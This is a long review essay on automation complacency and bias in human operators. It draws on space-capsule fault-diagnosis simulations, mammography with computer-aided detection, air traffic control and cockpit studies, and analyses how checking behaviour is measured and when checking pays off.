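# Information sampling and automation complacency: evidence from fault-diagnosis experiments and radiology with computer-aided detection

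## What is measured when people check an automated aid

Automation complacency means checking or monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and it applies wherever software gives advice and a person makes the final decision. The usual worry is that people stop checking an aid that is right nearly every time, so nobody notices when it goes wrong. Experimenters can test this because a person who wants evidence has to do something observable to get it, such as opening a reading or looking at part of an image. These acts are called information sampling, and researchers have recorded them in simulated control rooms and in radiology.

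In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS 2.0, a simulation in which an engineering student supervises the life-support system of a space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. When a fault occurs, a master alarm lights up, a clock starts counting, and a diagnostic aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve in the oxygen supply. The student can send the repair order at once or check the diagnosis first. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until a mouse click opens one of them for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four particular readings, called the necessary parameters, are enough to show whether the diagnosis is right. Checking competes with other work, because the student must also log the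 carbon dioxide level every minute and keep up with another small task. After a wrong repair order, the warning light stays red and the student must run the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete.

A radiologist in breast screening examines a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places a mark, or prompt, on any spot it classes as suspicious. If the image has no prompts, the breast may be healthy, or it may contain a cancer that the software failed to mark, an AI false negative. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) explains that designers intended CAD only to draw attention to places a radiologist might overlook. The radiologist still has to search the image. All of it is visible, but a person sees fine detail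 only near the point where the eye rests, so eye movements here do roughly what mouse clicks do in the capsule.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

If the student orders the repair when the valve was never blocked, the student commits a commission error, which means following an aid's advice although it is wrong. If the radiologist misses a cancer because no prompt pointed to it, the radiologist commits an omission error, which means failing to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not signal it. Omission errors also happen in control rooms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trace the two errors to two functions of AFIRA. An operator who relies too much on the alarm may miss a fault that triggers no alarm, and one who relies too much on the diagnosis may carry out the wrong repair.

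An omission error is defined partly by its cause. Radiologists also miss cancers without software, so a missed cancer on an unprompted image is an omission error only if the reader would have caught it unaided. That can't be observed in a single case, so researchers have to compare reading with the aid to reading without it.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Mosier and colleagues coined the phrase in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, and later work mostly concerned people who made bad decisions when given advice by a decision aid. The idea of complacency came from studies of monitoring tasks, in which a person supervises an automatic process and should check it from time to time. For years, research on how people decided and research on how often they checked proceeded separately.

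Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, in which people give the computer's advice too much weight. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on attentional processes much like those behind complacency. The student who accepts the blocked valve diagnosis without opening any readings has no other evidence to weigh, so poor weighing does not explain the decision. On their account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and cannot be overcome by simple practice.

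Alberdi and colleagues reasonably object that the word "complacency" passes judgement on the operator. They cite a different interpretation by Wickens and Dixon, in which people who know that an aid is imperfect may still rely on it to save effort for other tasks. Defining complacency by behaviour avoids assuming that the operator is content or lazy, but it requires a standard for how much checking is enough, which is difficult to set.

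### A chain with three links

According to the attentional explanation of these errors, a reliable aid leads people to sample less information, so they don't see the evidence that contradicts the aid, which leads to an error. An experiment could refute this causal sequence.

To show that a reliable aid reduces sampling, an experimenter has to measure sampling on the same task with and without the aid, or with a more reliable and a less reliable aid. A high error rate is not evidence that the aid reduced sampling.

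Totals, such as the number of readings opened, are also not enough to show that someone missed evidence against the aid. An operator who opens two readings instead of six may have opened the two that contained it. Researchers need to record which readings the operator did not open, or which parts of the image the radiologist did not look at, and whether the evidence against the aid was there.

The hardest step is showing that people erred because they hadn't seen the contrary evidence. At a minimum, people who never obtained that evidence should err more often than people who did. But people who check little may also be less skilled, busier, or more trusting, and any of these could cause errors for other reasons. A stronger test is to vary how much people check, keep everything else equal, and see whether the errors change too.

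Reduced checking is one of several proposed explanations for errors made with automated aids. For omission errors, Alberdi and colleagues describe two mechanisms besides reduced search. A reader may use the prompts for diagnosis, which the designers did not intend, and for instance drop a decision to recall a patient after seeing that the software marked nothing. Or the reader may raise the threshold for action, so that a moderately suspicious feature that would lead to recall in unaided reading no longer does so without a prompt. In both cases the reader has seen the feature. For commission errors, Manzey and colleagues likewise distinguish incomplete checking from discounting information that contradicts the aid and from looking at that information without taking it in.

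There is a further complication, which I think deserves more attention than it gets.

Readers can search less of an image even when they don't rely on the aid. False prompts take time to examine and dismiss, and Alberdi and colleagues describe how the resulting time pressure and overload can cut short the search of the rest of the image. Eye tracking would show much the same pattern as complacency, although the reader never trusted the software.

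### Clicks, seconds and fixations

Clicks give the cleanest record, because the AutoCAMS screen hides every reading that the operator has not opened. Bahner and colleagues turn them into a verification score:

verification score = necessary parameters opened ÷ all necessary parameters for that diagnosis

The score is the share of necessary parameters that an operator opens. Someone who opens three out of four scores 0.75, and someone who opens ten irrelevant readings but none of the necessary ones scores zero. The score covers only the time from when the operator acknowledges the alarm to when they order the repair. To measure how closely people watch a system that seems to be running well, Bahner and colleagues count clicks per minute in the last two minutes before a fault.

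If the operator never opened a reading, that is strong evidence that they lacked its value during the check. Opening a reading is much weaker evidence that they took in the value, because it was on the screen for ten seconds and the log file does not show whether they read the number, understood it or compared it with the diagnosis.

Viewing time is easy to record but hard to interpret. *Lung lesions*, a paper in the journal *Radiology* on viewing time and detection, reports that detection fell considerably when readers had less than four seconds, though they caught a large proportion of obvious cancers even in a very brief viewing. With unlimited time, they still missed 26% of subtle cancers, at a false-positive rate of 20%. Total reading time also doesn't show how readers divided their time. If a radiologist spends twenty seconds dismissing false prompts and ten seconds less on the rest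 of the image, total reading time rises even though the search is poorer.

Eye trackers show where people look by recording fixations, pauses of the eye on one spot. From these, researchers calculate fixation coverage, the share of an image that falls within a set distance of any fixation. The choice of distance can change the coverage figure a great deal. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, discuss the useful field of view, the area around a fixation within which a person can do the task at hand. In one experiment with faint lung nodules, small rounded spots on a chest image, the most effective radius was 3.5 degrees of visual angle. In another, which showed each image for 300 milliseconds, detection halved when the nodule lay 5 degrees from fixation. A circle with a radius of 5 degrees has about twice the area of one with a radius of 3.5. Wu and Wolfe have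 more confidence in relative statements, such as that readers covered more of the image in one condition than in another, provided that the useful field did not change between the two.

Looking at less of the image is one sign of a radiologist's growing expertise, so low coverage is not always a fault. Wu and Wolfe compare the radiologist to someone looking for a pepper grinder, who sensibly doesn't search the kitchen floor.

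Readers' fixations only partly explained which nodules they found in a lung CT experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging. Readers covered on average 26.7% of the lung tissue. Of their 992 correct detections, 990 lay within 50 pixels of a gaze point, so looking near a nodule was almost necessary for finding it, but it was far from sufficient. At the low end, a reader's search included 100 of the 157 nodules and missed the other 57. The reader reported 47 of those 100 and left 53 unreported.

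### Missed after looking

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody had already sorted missed lesions along these lines in 1978, with eye recordings of clinicians who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the cut-offs, a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule and a dwell time of 600 milliseconds, along with the share of each error:

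- Search errors, about 30%: the eye never fixated the nodule.
- Recognition errors, about 25%: the eye rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds and moved on.
- Decision errors, about 45%: the eye stayed longer, and the clinician still did not report it.

Only search errors clearly fit the three-link chain. In a decision error, the reader has sampled the evidence and dismissed it. A recognition error falls in between, because the reader may or may not have taken in any information from a glance. Around 70% of the misses in this experiment happened after the eye had reached the nodule. If CAD makes readers complacent in the sense of looking less, search errors in particular should become more common.

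The distinction between recognition and decision errors is imprecise. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that a single cut-off for viewing time may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. This may matter little for lung nodules, since readers looked at 65% of the missed nodules in one data set for more than a second, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*. The proportion of each type of error also varies between types of image, so an experiment on mammography with prompts needs its own unaided baseline. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a relatively small proportion of decision errors in chest CT and almost no search errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon.

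### Accuracy, and test sets full of disease

Data on radiologists' errors come mostly from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true state the researchers already know. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they do not flag.

In a hypothetical example, a CAD program with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is run on two groups. One is a test set of 200 cases, half of them with cancer. The other is 2,000 women in ordinary screening, 10 of whom have cancer.

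| | Test set (200 cases) | Screening (2,000 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a prompt | 90 | 9 |
| Cancers without a prompt (AI false negatives) | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy cases with a prompt (AI false positives) | 20 | 398 |
| Healthy cases without a prompt | 80 | 1,592 |

The test set is enriched, meaning that disease is far more common in it than in ordinary practice. Researchers enrich test sets because they would otherwise wait a very long time for enough unmarked cancers to study. But enrichment changes what a user can infer from the same software's output. In the test set, 82% of prompted cases have cancer, compared with about 2% in screening, and an unmarked cancer appears once in 20 cases instead of once in 2,000.

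Now suppose a reader recalls 85 of the 100 cancers and 25 of the 100 healthy cases unaided, but 80 and 15 with the software. Sensitivity has dropped from 85% to 80%, while specificity has risen from 75% to 85%. This could happen because the reader searched less, or because the reader searched just as thoroughly but applied a stricter standard for recall. Only a record of the search can help distinguish these explanations.

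Enrichment can also affect whether complacency develops. Bahner and colleagues cite several experiments in which even a single failure of an aid sharply reduced people's trust in it. A radiologist who notices an unmarked cancer early in a test set may search the remaining cases harder than she would in the clinic, where she could have come to expect correct output after months of seeing it.

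## Fewer fixations and missed failures in display monitoring

The earliest experimental evidence of harm from complacency came from a study that counted missed failures but did not record where people looked. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Each person did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected, and the person had to notice the ones it missed.

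The automated routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency. When participants had only the monitoring to do, they caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

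The single-task result shows that the malfunctions were visible enough to detect. Boredom can't fully explain the misses, since people who only monitored presumably had the most boring job. People missed failures when other work competed with the monitoring, which fits the attentional account, but they didn't necessarily look at the system readings less. Someone busy with the tracking task might glance at a reading as often as before and not take it in, or might see the malfunction and leave it for the automated routine to handle. A count of missed failures can't distinguish either case from looking less often.

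Missed failures nevertheless became a common measure of complacency. In a 1999 study, for example, De Waard and colleagues treated missing an error, or responding to it very slowly, as the sign of complacency. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues varied the automation's reliability and found that people detected more failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task manually. This is useful evidence about performance, but it also doesn't show how people sampled information.

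Detection data also fit explanations that don't mention attitudes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of the operator as a connectionist network, made of simple units whose connections change with experience. The simulation accounts for the basic complacency effect and for the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and returning control to the operator from time to time. If a network with no feelings of trust or contentment can produce this pattern, the pattern alone can't show that the human participants had grown too trusting.

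### Controllers who missed a conflict

Researchers could fill the gap by studying air traffic controllers. Under a proposal called Free Flight, controllers would watch the airspace and step in only in emergencies, rather than actively direct aircraft. Controllers in that passive role have trouble intervening in time, so designers proposed software to detect conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. Controllers can still find conflicts without the software by studying the radar display.

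Metzger (2001), in *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, ran three simulations of this arrangement with professional controllers and recorded their eye movements. While the aid worked reliably, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When it became unreliable, they detected conflicts better manually than with the aid. Metzger reports that the eye movement data could explain the difference.

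In the 2005 journal article *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman studied experienced, fully qualified controllers using a conflict aid. When the aid failed to report a conflict, the controllers who missed it had made fewer fixations on the radar display than those who caught it, as the three-link chain predicts. This result connects looking and detecting in the same people, which the 1993 experiment could not do.

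The study cannot establish that looking at the radar less caused controllers to miss failures, because the researchers did not assign anyone to look less. Controllers who scan the radar often may also be better at predicting flight paths. Fully qualified controllers are also hard to recruit in large numbers, and splitting a small sample by outcome leaves subgroups so small that one or two unusual people can shift the average.

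A count of fixations on the radar display also doesn't show which aircraft the controller looked at, or when. Only two of the many aircraft are in conflict, and a controller could look at the display often without comparing those two in time to act.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) revisited constant reliability, examining scanning, trust and failure detection together. They found that poor monitoring was more likely with highly reliable automation, particularly when people received no explanation of why the automation behaved as it did. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, they studied automation whose reliability depended on the circumstances. This matters for judging complacency because people who know when an aid is likely to fail can look more often at those times and less often at others. Without that knowledge, someone who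 knows only that the aid is usually right may look too little when it fails, without being careless.

### Misses by an ideal observer

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed failures. They disliked the blame the word implies, as Alberdi and colleagues later did. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Their more damaging, logical objection, which Moray took up again in 2003, is that a person monitoring several displays cannot watch all of them all the time. Even an ideal observer, who looks at each display exactly as often as they should, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails.

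A missed failure is therefore not evidence of complacency unless we know how often an ideal observer would have looked. Moray called monitoring at that ideal rate "eutactic". A complacent operator looks less often, and a sceptical operator looks more often. The standard is easier to set in the fault-diagnosis experiments, because Manzey and colleagues could specify in advance which readings would verify each diagnosis.

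Some invented numbers show how large the problem can be. Suppose that an operator has two other tasks and can spare one quick look at the gauges every 20 seconds without letting either task slip. Suppose also that a failure stays visible for 10 seconds. Then:

chance of catching the failure = time it stays visible ÷ time between looks = 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

The ideal observer misses half of the failures, while a complacent operator who looks only every 40 seconds misses three quarters. An experimenter could easily tell them apart over a hundred failures, with about 50 misses against 75. Telling them apart from a single failure is nearly impossible, because the complacent operator is only one and a half times as likely to miss it. Researchers studying aids that rarely fail often have only a few failures per participant.

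The objection only partly undermines the 1993 experiment. Even if eye tracking had shown that people with constant reliability looked at the system readings less than people with alternating reliability, Moray could still answer that the alternating group was looking more often than it needed to, perhaps neglecting the tracking or the fuel. Constant high reliability also makes failures rarer, so some reduction in looking would be sensible. Looking less is harder to excuse when reliability is constantly low, because the routine fails often and the ideal rate of looking should be high.

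### When a check is worth its cost

To state an optimum, one has to put a value on the check. For a single piece of advice, let p be the chance that the aid is wrong and d the chance that a check would reveal it. Let L be the loss from following wrong advice, and c the cost of the check in time, effort or neglect of other work. A check then saves p × d × L on average, so checking pays when

p × d × L > c

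Suppose d = 0.9, L = 1,000 and c = 5, with L and c in the same arbitrary units. If the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 on average, well above c. If the aid is wrong in 0.2% of cases, a check saves only 1.8 on average and is not worth making. A check breaks even when the error rate is about 0.56%, or one wrong answer in 180.

The same numbers over 1,000 pieces of advice give an odd result:

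| | Aid wrong in 2% of cases | Aid wrong in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong advice caught if the person checks everything | 18 | 1.8 |
| Loss avoided by checking everything | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Cost of checking everything | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Better policy | check everything | check nothing |
| Errors left under the better policy | 2 | 2 |

One person checks every time and the other never does, but both follow wrong advice twice in a thousand cases. By this standard, neither is complacent. An experimenter who counted only their checks would call the second person grossly negligent, even though both make the same number of errors.

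The only sensible policies here are to check everything or to check nothing, because every case has the same p. In practice, some advice is more doubtful than the rest, and a person who can identify it will check selectively. The formula then applies to each case with its own p.

Monitoring a display adds the question of how often to look. Suppose, again as an illustration, that failures begin at random at a rate of λ per minute, that each minute before the operator notices costs K, and that each look costs c. Someone who looks every T minutes pays c/T per minute for looking. A failure waits T/2 minutes on average before the next look, so delay costs λKT/2 per minute. Looking more often raises the first cost and lowers the second, and their sum is smallest at

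T = √(2c ÷ λK)

With c = 5, one failure every 100 minutes and K = 10, the best interval between looks is 10 minutes. If the automation fails only once every 1,000 minutes, the best interval rises to about 32 minutes, so a tenfold gain in reliability should cut the number of looks by about two thirds. A drop in sampling when an aid becomes more reliable is therefore a sign of complacency only if the person looks less often than the new optimum.

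*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) provides data to compare with this rule. Ninety-six participants watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both high and low workload, while an eye tracker recorded their attention. They divided it roughly equally among the displays. If each display had the same number of events and the same stakes, the 70% display would fail six times as often as the 95% display, and under the rule above people should look at it about 2.4 times as often (the square root of six). By that standard, participants looked too little at the least reliable display relative to the most reliable one. This is poor monitoring, but it differs from the usual account, in which people neglect a display because they have come to trust it.

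Their detection of failures also stayed mostly the same across the three levels of reliability, as one would expect if they looked at each display about equally. Detection fell under high workload. They failed to detect automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. A plausible reason is that a false alarm draws their eyes to the display, whereas after a miss they have to find the problem unprompted. Even if people looked at each display equally, they may not have looked enough overall, and judging that would require the actual values of c and K.

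### What the formula leaves out

The operator usually does not know p. After 100 correct answers in a row, an operator can't tell whether the aid errs once in 150 cases or once in 1,500, though in the example above checking is worthwhile only at the higher rate. The operator would need to see about 540 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the 0.56% threshold. Even that holds only if the error rate stays constant and the operator finds out each time whether the aid was right, which may not happen once the operator stops checking.

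The cost c of looking at a gauge changes from minute to minute. It is almost zero when a person has no other work and high when the aircraft is drifting off course. This plausibly explains why people in the 1993 experiment detected failures so well when monitoring was their only task. It also means that a designer can raise the optimal rate of checking by making the evidence quicker to reach, without appealing to trust or vigilance.

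The product p × d × L omits two effects of checking. First, the person may misread the evidence and reject correct advice. Suppose that this happens in 2% of the checks on correct advice and does as much harm as following wrong advice. With an aid that is wrong in 2% of cases, the average harm is 0.98 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 19.6 per check, which exceeds the saving of 18. Second, checking may preserve skills and an understanding of the system that the operator will need if the automation breaks down. Manzey and colleagues list the loss of both among the possible consequences of automation.

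The largest omission is probably who decides the value of L. The operator bears c immediately, in effort and lost time, while the loss may fall on passengers or patients, who would presumably set L much higher. An employer who demands both speed and thorough checking leaves the operator to reconcile incompatible values of c and L. The same skipped check can be reasonable by the operator's values and complacent by the passengers', and the calculation doesn't determine whose values to use.

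Low stakes in the laboratory make this worse. In one of the capsule experiments, Manzey and colleagues paid each student €70 for completing the study. A wrong repair order meant some extra manual work for the student but harmed no one. Low sampling under those conditions may be sensible for the student and still tell us little about what the same person would do in a real control room. Professional controllers in a simulator bring habits from work where L is very large, which is one good reason to study them despite the small samples.

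There is still no settled standard for how pilots should monitor displays in real cockpits. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the data and guidance on this as still limited. Investigators can often establish that a crew missed something, but it is much harder to establish how often a competent crew with the same workload would have looked at that display.

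### Pilots who looked at the mode display

Even a perfect standard for how people should look at displays would not cover what they do after looking. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied 20 experienced airline pilots in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each pilot flew a one-hour scenario with challenging events involving the automation, while the researchers recorded the pilots' actions, eye movements and understanding of the automation. The aircraft's autopilot has many modes, each controlling the flight path or speed by different rules. The aircraft can change mode automatically, and a small cockpit display shows the current mode. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in a different mode.

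The pilots monitored basic flight parameters, such as airspeed, far more than the displays that showed what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify the modes they had selected or to notice when the mode changed automatically. These findings fit an explanation based on reduced sampling, but in other cases pilots looked at the mode display and did not process it deeply enough to understand what the mode meant for the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers attributed the problems partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complex modes and partly to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to observe.

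Those gaps matter because a reading contradicts a pilot's expectations only if the pilot knows what it implies. On some aircraft, for example, the autothrottle (the system that adjusts engine power) can enter a mode labelled HOLD, in which it stops managing airspeed. A pilot who reads the label and assumes that the system is still holding the speed has seen the evidence but misunderstood it. Looking more often would only confirm the mistake. In the formula, d is low for this pilot, and c has little effect.

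Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite the 747 study as evidence that a fixation does not guarantee awareness or understanding. They also note that an operator may be aware of information without fixating it, as when a colleague reads a value aloud. Fixation counts can therefore overstate or understate awareness.

The percentage of time that pilots spend looking at each display summarizes their habits well, but it does not show when they looked. One pilot may look at the autothrottle mode many times in an hour but never after it changes to HOLD, while another looks only once, one second after the change. The first pilot would have the better monitoring score, even though only the other pilot would have seen the warning.

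## Partial checks of a fault diagnosis and the errors that followed

The AutoCAMS space-capsule simulation avoids much of the difficulty with total viewing times because its log file records which readings an operator opened and when.

### From alarm to repair order

Hockey and colleagues built the original version of the simulation to study how stress affects complex work. In the modified version that Bahner and colleagues used, a fault normally runs like this:

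1. A valve or sensor fails. The master alarm comes on, and the diagnostic aid, AFIRA, displays a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions.
2. The operator clicks an icon to acknowledge the alarm.
3. The operator can now open readings to check the diagnosis, including a history graph of the past four minutes.
4. The operator steadies the faulty subsystem by hand and picks a repair order from a maintenance menu.
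5. The repair takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was right, AFIRA displays a success message, and the operator confirms that every value is back in range before switching the alarm mode off.

The operator can skip step 3, which leaves more time for the two secondary tasks. These are logging every minute and clicking a connection symbol as fast as possible whenever it appears. The ten-second limit also makes checking laborious, because a reading may vanish before the operator has compared it with the next one.

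The later version, AutoCAMS 2.0, has nine possible malfunctions, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. Manzey and colleagues list blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves, defective sensors and a defective mixer valve. Some of these faults look alike, so an operator has to compare several readings to tell them apart.

### Scoring one check

To compute a verification score, researchers need a list of the readings that each diagnosis requires. Manzey and colleagues used a task analysis of each fault to make this list. The simplest faults need two readings, and those of medium complexity need three or four. The most complex need two readings plus two interventions, in which the operator acts on the system to distinguish between two possible diagnoses.

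Suppose that AFIRA reports a blocked oxygen valve, and that checking this takes three readings. The readings and values here are invented to show the arithmetic:

| True fault | Oxygen history graph | Flow through the valve | Oxygen tank level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked valve | falling | low | steady |
| Leak between tank and valve | falling | low | falling |
| Defective oxygen sensor | falling | normal | falling |

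Now suppose the true fault is the leak. An operator who opens the graph and the flow meter scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 but has seen nothing that contradicts AFIRA. An operator who opens only the tank level scores 0.33 but has seen the contradiction, because a blocked valve would have left the level steady. An operator who opens all three scores 1, and further clicks don't raise the score.

So a middling score doesn't show whether the operator saw the decisive reading. An average over several faults also doesn't show how the operator divided the checking among them. An operator who checks half of the diagnoses completely and the rest not at all averages 0.5, and so does one who opens half of the readings every time. When a diagnosis is wrong, the first operator has an even chance of seeing all the evidence, while the second never sees all of it.

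The score meets Moray's demand for a stated standard of checking. The list of readings is fixed before anyone starts the simulation, so the researchers can't adjust it after seeing who made an error. Bahner and colleagues treat a score of 1 as no complacency and 0 as extreme complacency.

That scale treats a complete check as the standard for every diagnosis, but under an optimal-sampling rule, operators would not always check completely when an aid rarely fails. The instructions partly justify the standard, because the experimenters told everyone that AFIRA could fail and warned them to cross-check. An operator who skipped readings therefore did less than instructed, even if skipping them was a sensible use of time.

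The score also depends on how many readings Bahner and colleagues counted as "relevant" to a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues later separated relevant readings, which are useful for a cross-check, from necessary ones, the subset that is enough to confirm or reject the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues probably meant something close to the necessary set, since they describe readings that an operator should look at to verify the diagnosis. If their list was broader, an operator could have checked every necessary reading and still scored only 0.8.

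No comparable standard exists for the clicks per minute between faults. Bahner and colleagues don't specify how many clicks an ideal operator would make or on which readings.

### Wrong diagnoses during training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced the verification score in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants. During training, some participants received wrong diagnoses from AFIRA, while others only heard that the aid might fail. All of them then worked with the aid, which gave correct diagnoses for some time before it gave a wrong one.

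Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, though not always completely. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the test, and these participants had generally checked AFIRA's diagnoses less than they should have. Only a minority of those who had checked everything necessary made the error.

This experiment is stronger evidence for part of the causal chain than a comparison of careful and careless people would be, because the researchers decided who would see wrong diagnoses in training. Participants' checking changed accordingly, so sampling responds to what people know about an aid's failures and is not simply a fixed trait.

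It is harder to establish from these numbers that less checking led to more errors. Five of the 24 participants (21%) made errors. If each training condition had 12 participants, the chance of all five being among those who had only heard the warning would be about 2% even if training had no effect, and the chance of at least four being in that group would be about 16%. The experiment could show that exposure to wrong diagnoses improved checking, but it had very little power to show that better checking prevented errors.

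### Missed alarms during training

Bahner and colleagues then tested a different failure with 24 engineering students, aged 21 to 29 and new to AutoCAMS. Each student received €40. One did not follow the prescribed procedure for detecting faults, so the analysis covers the other 23. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session, then returned on another day to work with AFIRA.

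Training with the aid included ten faults. For about half of the students, AFIRA raised no alarm for two of the ten and diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenter had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults. The other students saw no AFIRA failures in training and only heard the warning.

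The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA reported and diagnosed faults 1 to 9, 11 and 12 correctly. It gave no alarm for faults 10 and 13, and it misdiagnosed fault 14. The researchers could therefore measure each student's habits over nine correct diagnoses and then see how the same student handled both kinds of failure.

Over those nine faults, students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. Training with missed alarms had no detectable effect on this percentage. The percentage also did not fall significantly from the first three faults to the last three, as it might have if each correct diagnosis had made students check a little less.

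A score of 60% shows that the checks were incomplete, but not whether AFIRA was the cause, because the researchers did not report what the students opened when they diagnosed faults without the aid. Manzey and colleagues found an average of 93.5% in a later experiment that scored only necessary readings, so the figure depends on the list, the training or both.

### Who followed the wrong diagnosis

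At fault 14, 17 of the 23 students (74%) sent the wrong repair order. Their training made no difference here either. Bahner and colleagues found that, over the first nine faults, the six students who rejected the diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for the 17 who followed it. The difference was statistically significant at the 1% level.

This is much better evidence for the attentional explanation than a count of missed failures. The scores come from before the error, when AFIRA's diagnoses were still correct, so the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis can't have scored higher because they had noticed something odd and looked for more evidence.

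This contrast still compares people who were not assigned to check more or less, so skill could both raise the verification score and independently prevent the error. A student who remembers how to tell a leak from a blocked valve scores well by knowing which readings to open, and also knows what they mean. A student who has forgotten may click just as often but open unhelpful readings, and may not recognise a contradiction on the screen. The score therefore partly measures knowledge, which makes skill a more serious rival explanation here than it would be for a simple count of clicks.

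The students had spent hours on manual diagnosis, which should have narrowed the differences in skill. In later experiments with AutoCAMS 2.0, participants also had to pass a test before taking part, but neither measure makes everyone equally skilled.

Motivation could have a similar effect. A conscientious student might open more readings and also think harder about each one, and only the extra thinking might matter. But if the six had been more conscientious in general, they should also have sampled more between faults and overlooked fewer of the missed alarms, and Bahner and colleagues found no reliable difference in either. This is weak evidence because one group had only six people, but it fits a difference in how people handled diagnoses better than a difference in overall effort.

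The small group also makes the size of the gap, 0.40, uncertain. If one of the six had averaged 0.3 instead of 0.9, the group's mean would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.79, though the gap would probably still have been in the same direction.

### Complete checks at the critical fault

Bahner and colleagues looked at whether students checked fault 14 itself, as well as at their average checking habits. About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings needed to refute it. The other 20% had opened all of them and still sent the wrong repair order.

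Incomplete checking may have caused fewer than 80% of the errors, because some of these students might have followed the diagnosis even if they had opened every reading, as others did. A better comparison would measure how often each kind of check led to an error. That requires knowing what the six students who rejected the diagnosis checked, which Bahner and colleagues do not report for fault 14.

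Still, it is possible to work out the version most favourable to the sampling explanation. Twenty per cent of 17 is between three and four people, so take three. Suppose also that all six who rejected the diagnosis had checked it completely:

| Check of fault 14 | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 14 | 0 |
| Complete | 3 | 6 |

Under these assumptions, everyone who checked incompletely made the error, and so did a third of those who checked completely. If any of the six had rejected the diagnosis after an incomplete check, the failure rate among complete checkers would be higher. If two had, it would be three out of seven.

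The favourable version would strongly support the idea that an incomplete check is dangerous, but it would also mean that a complete check was far from safe. If the 14 had all checked completely and then erred at the same rate of one in three, about nine or ten of them would have avoided the error. That estimate assumes they would have understood the readings as well as the students who opened them unprompted, and a difference in skill makes this doubtful.

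### Noticing a fault without an alarm

Fault 10 tested a different kind of monitoring, because AFIRA raised no alarm and the student had to notice from the readings that something was drifting. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if the student had not switched on the alarm mode before a value passed the outer boundary of its target range.

Training with missed alarms had a large effect. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked fault 10, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages match eight of ten students and two of eleven.

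The students trained with missed alarms had also sampled more in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, averaging 19.06 clicks a minute against 14.43 for the others. So the training increased sampling and reduced omission errors, as one would expect if the extra sampling had prevented the errors.

Bahner and colleagues compared the students who caught fault 10 with those who overlooked it, and found no reliable difference in verification scores or in the number of clicks they made between faults. If training had worked by making people sample more, the students who caught the fault should have sampled more than those who missed it.

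The result doesn't support the idea that more sampling helped, but the comparison was too weak to rule it out. Nine of the eleven students who caught the fault had experienced missed alarms in training, and eight of the ten who overlooked it had not. If everyone had clicked at the average rate for their training, those who caught the fault would have made 18.2 clicks a minute and those who overlooked it 15.4. The difference of 4.6 clicks a minute between the two kinds of training barely reached statistical significance, so this smaller difference probably would not have.

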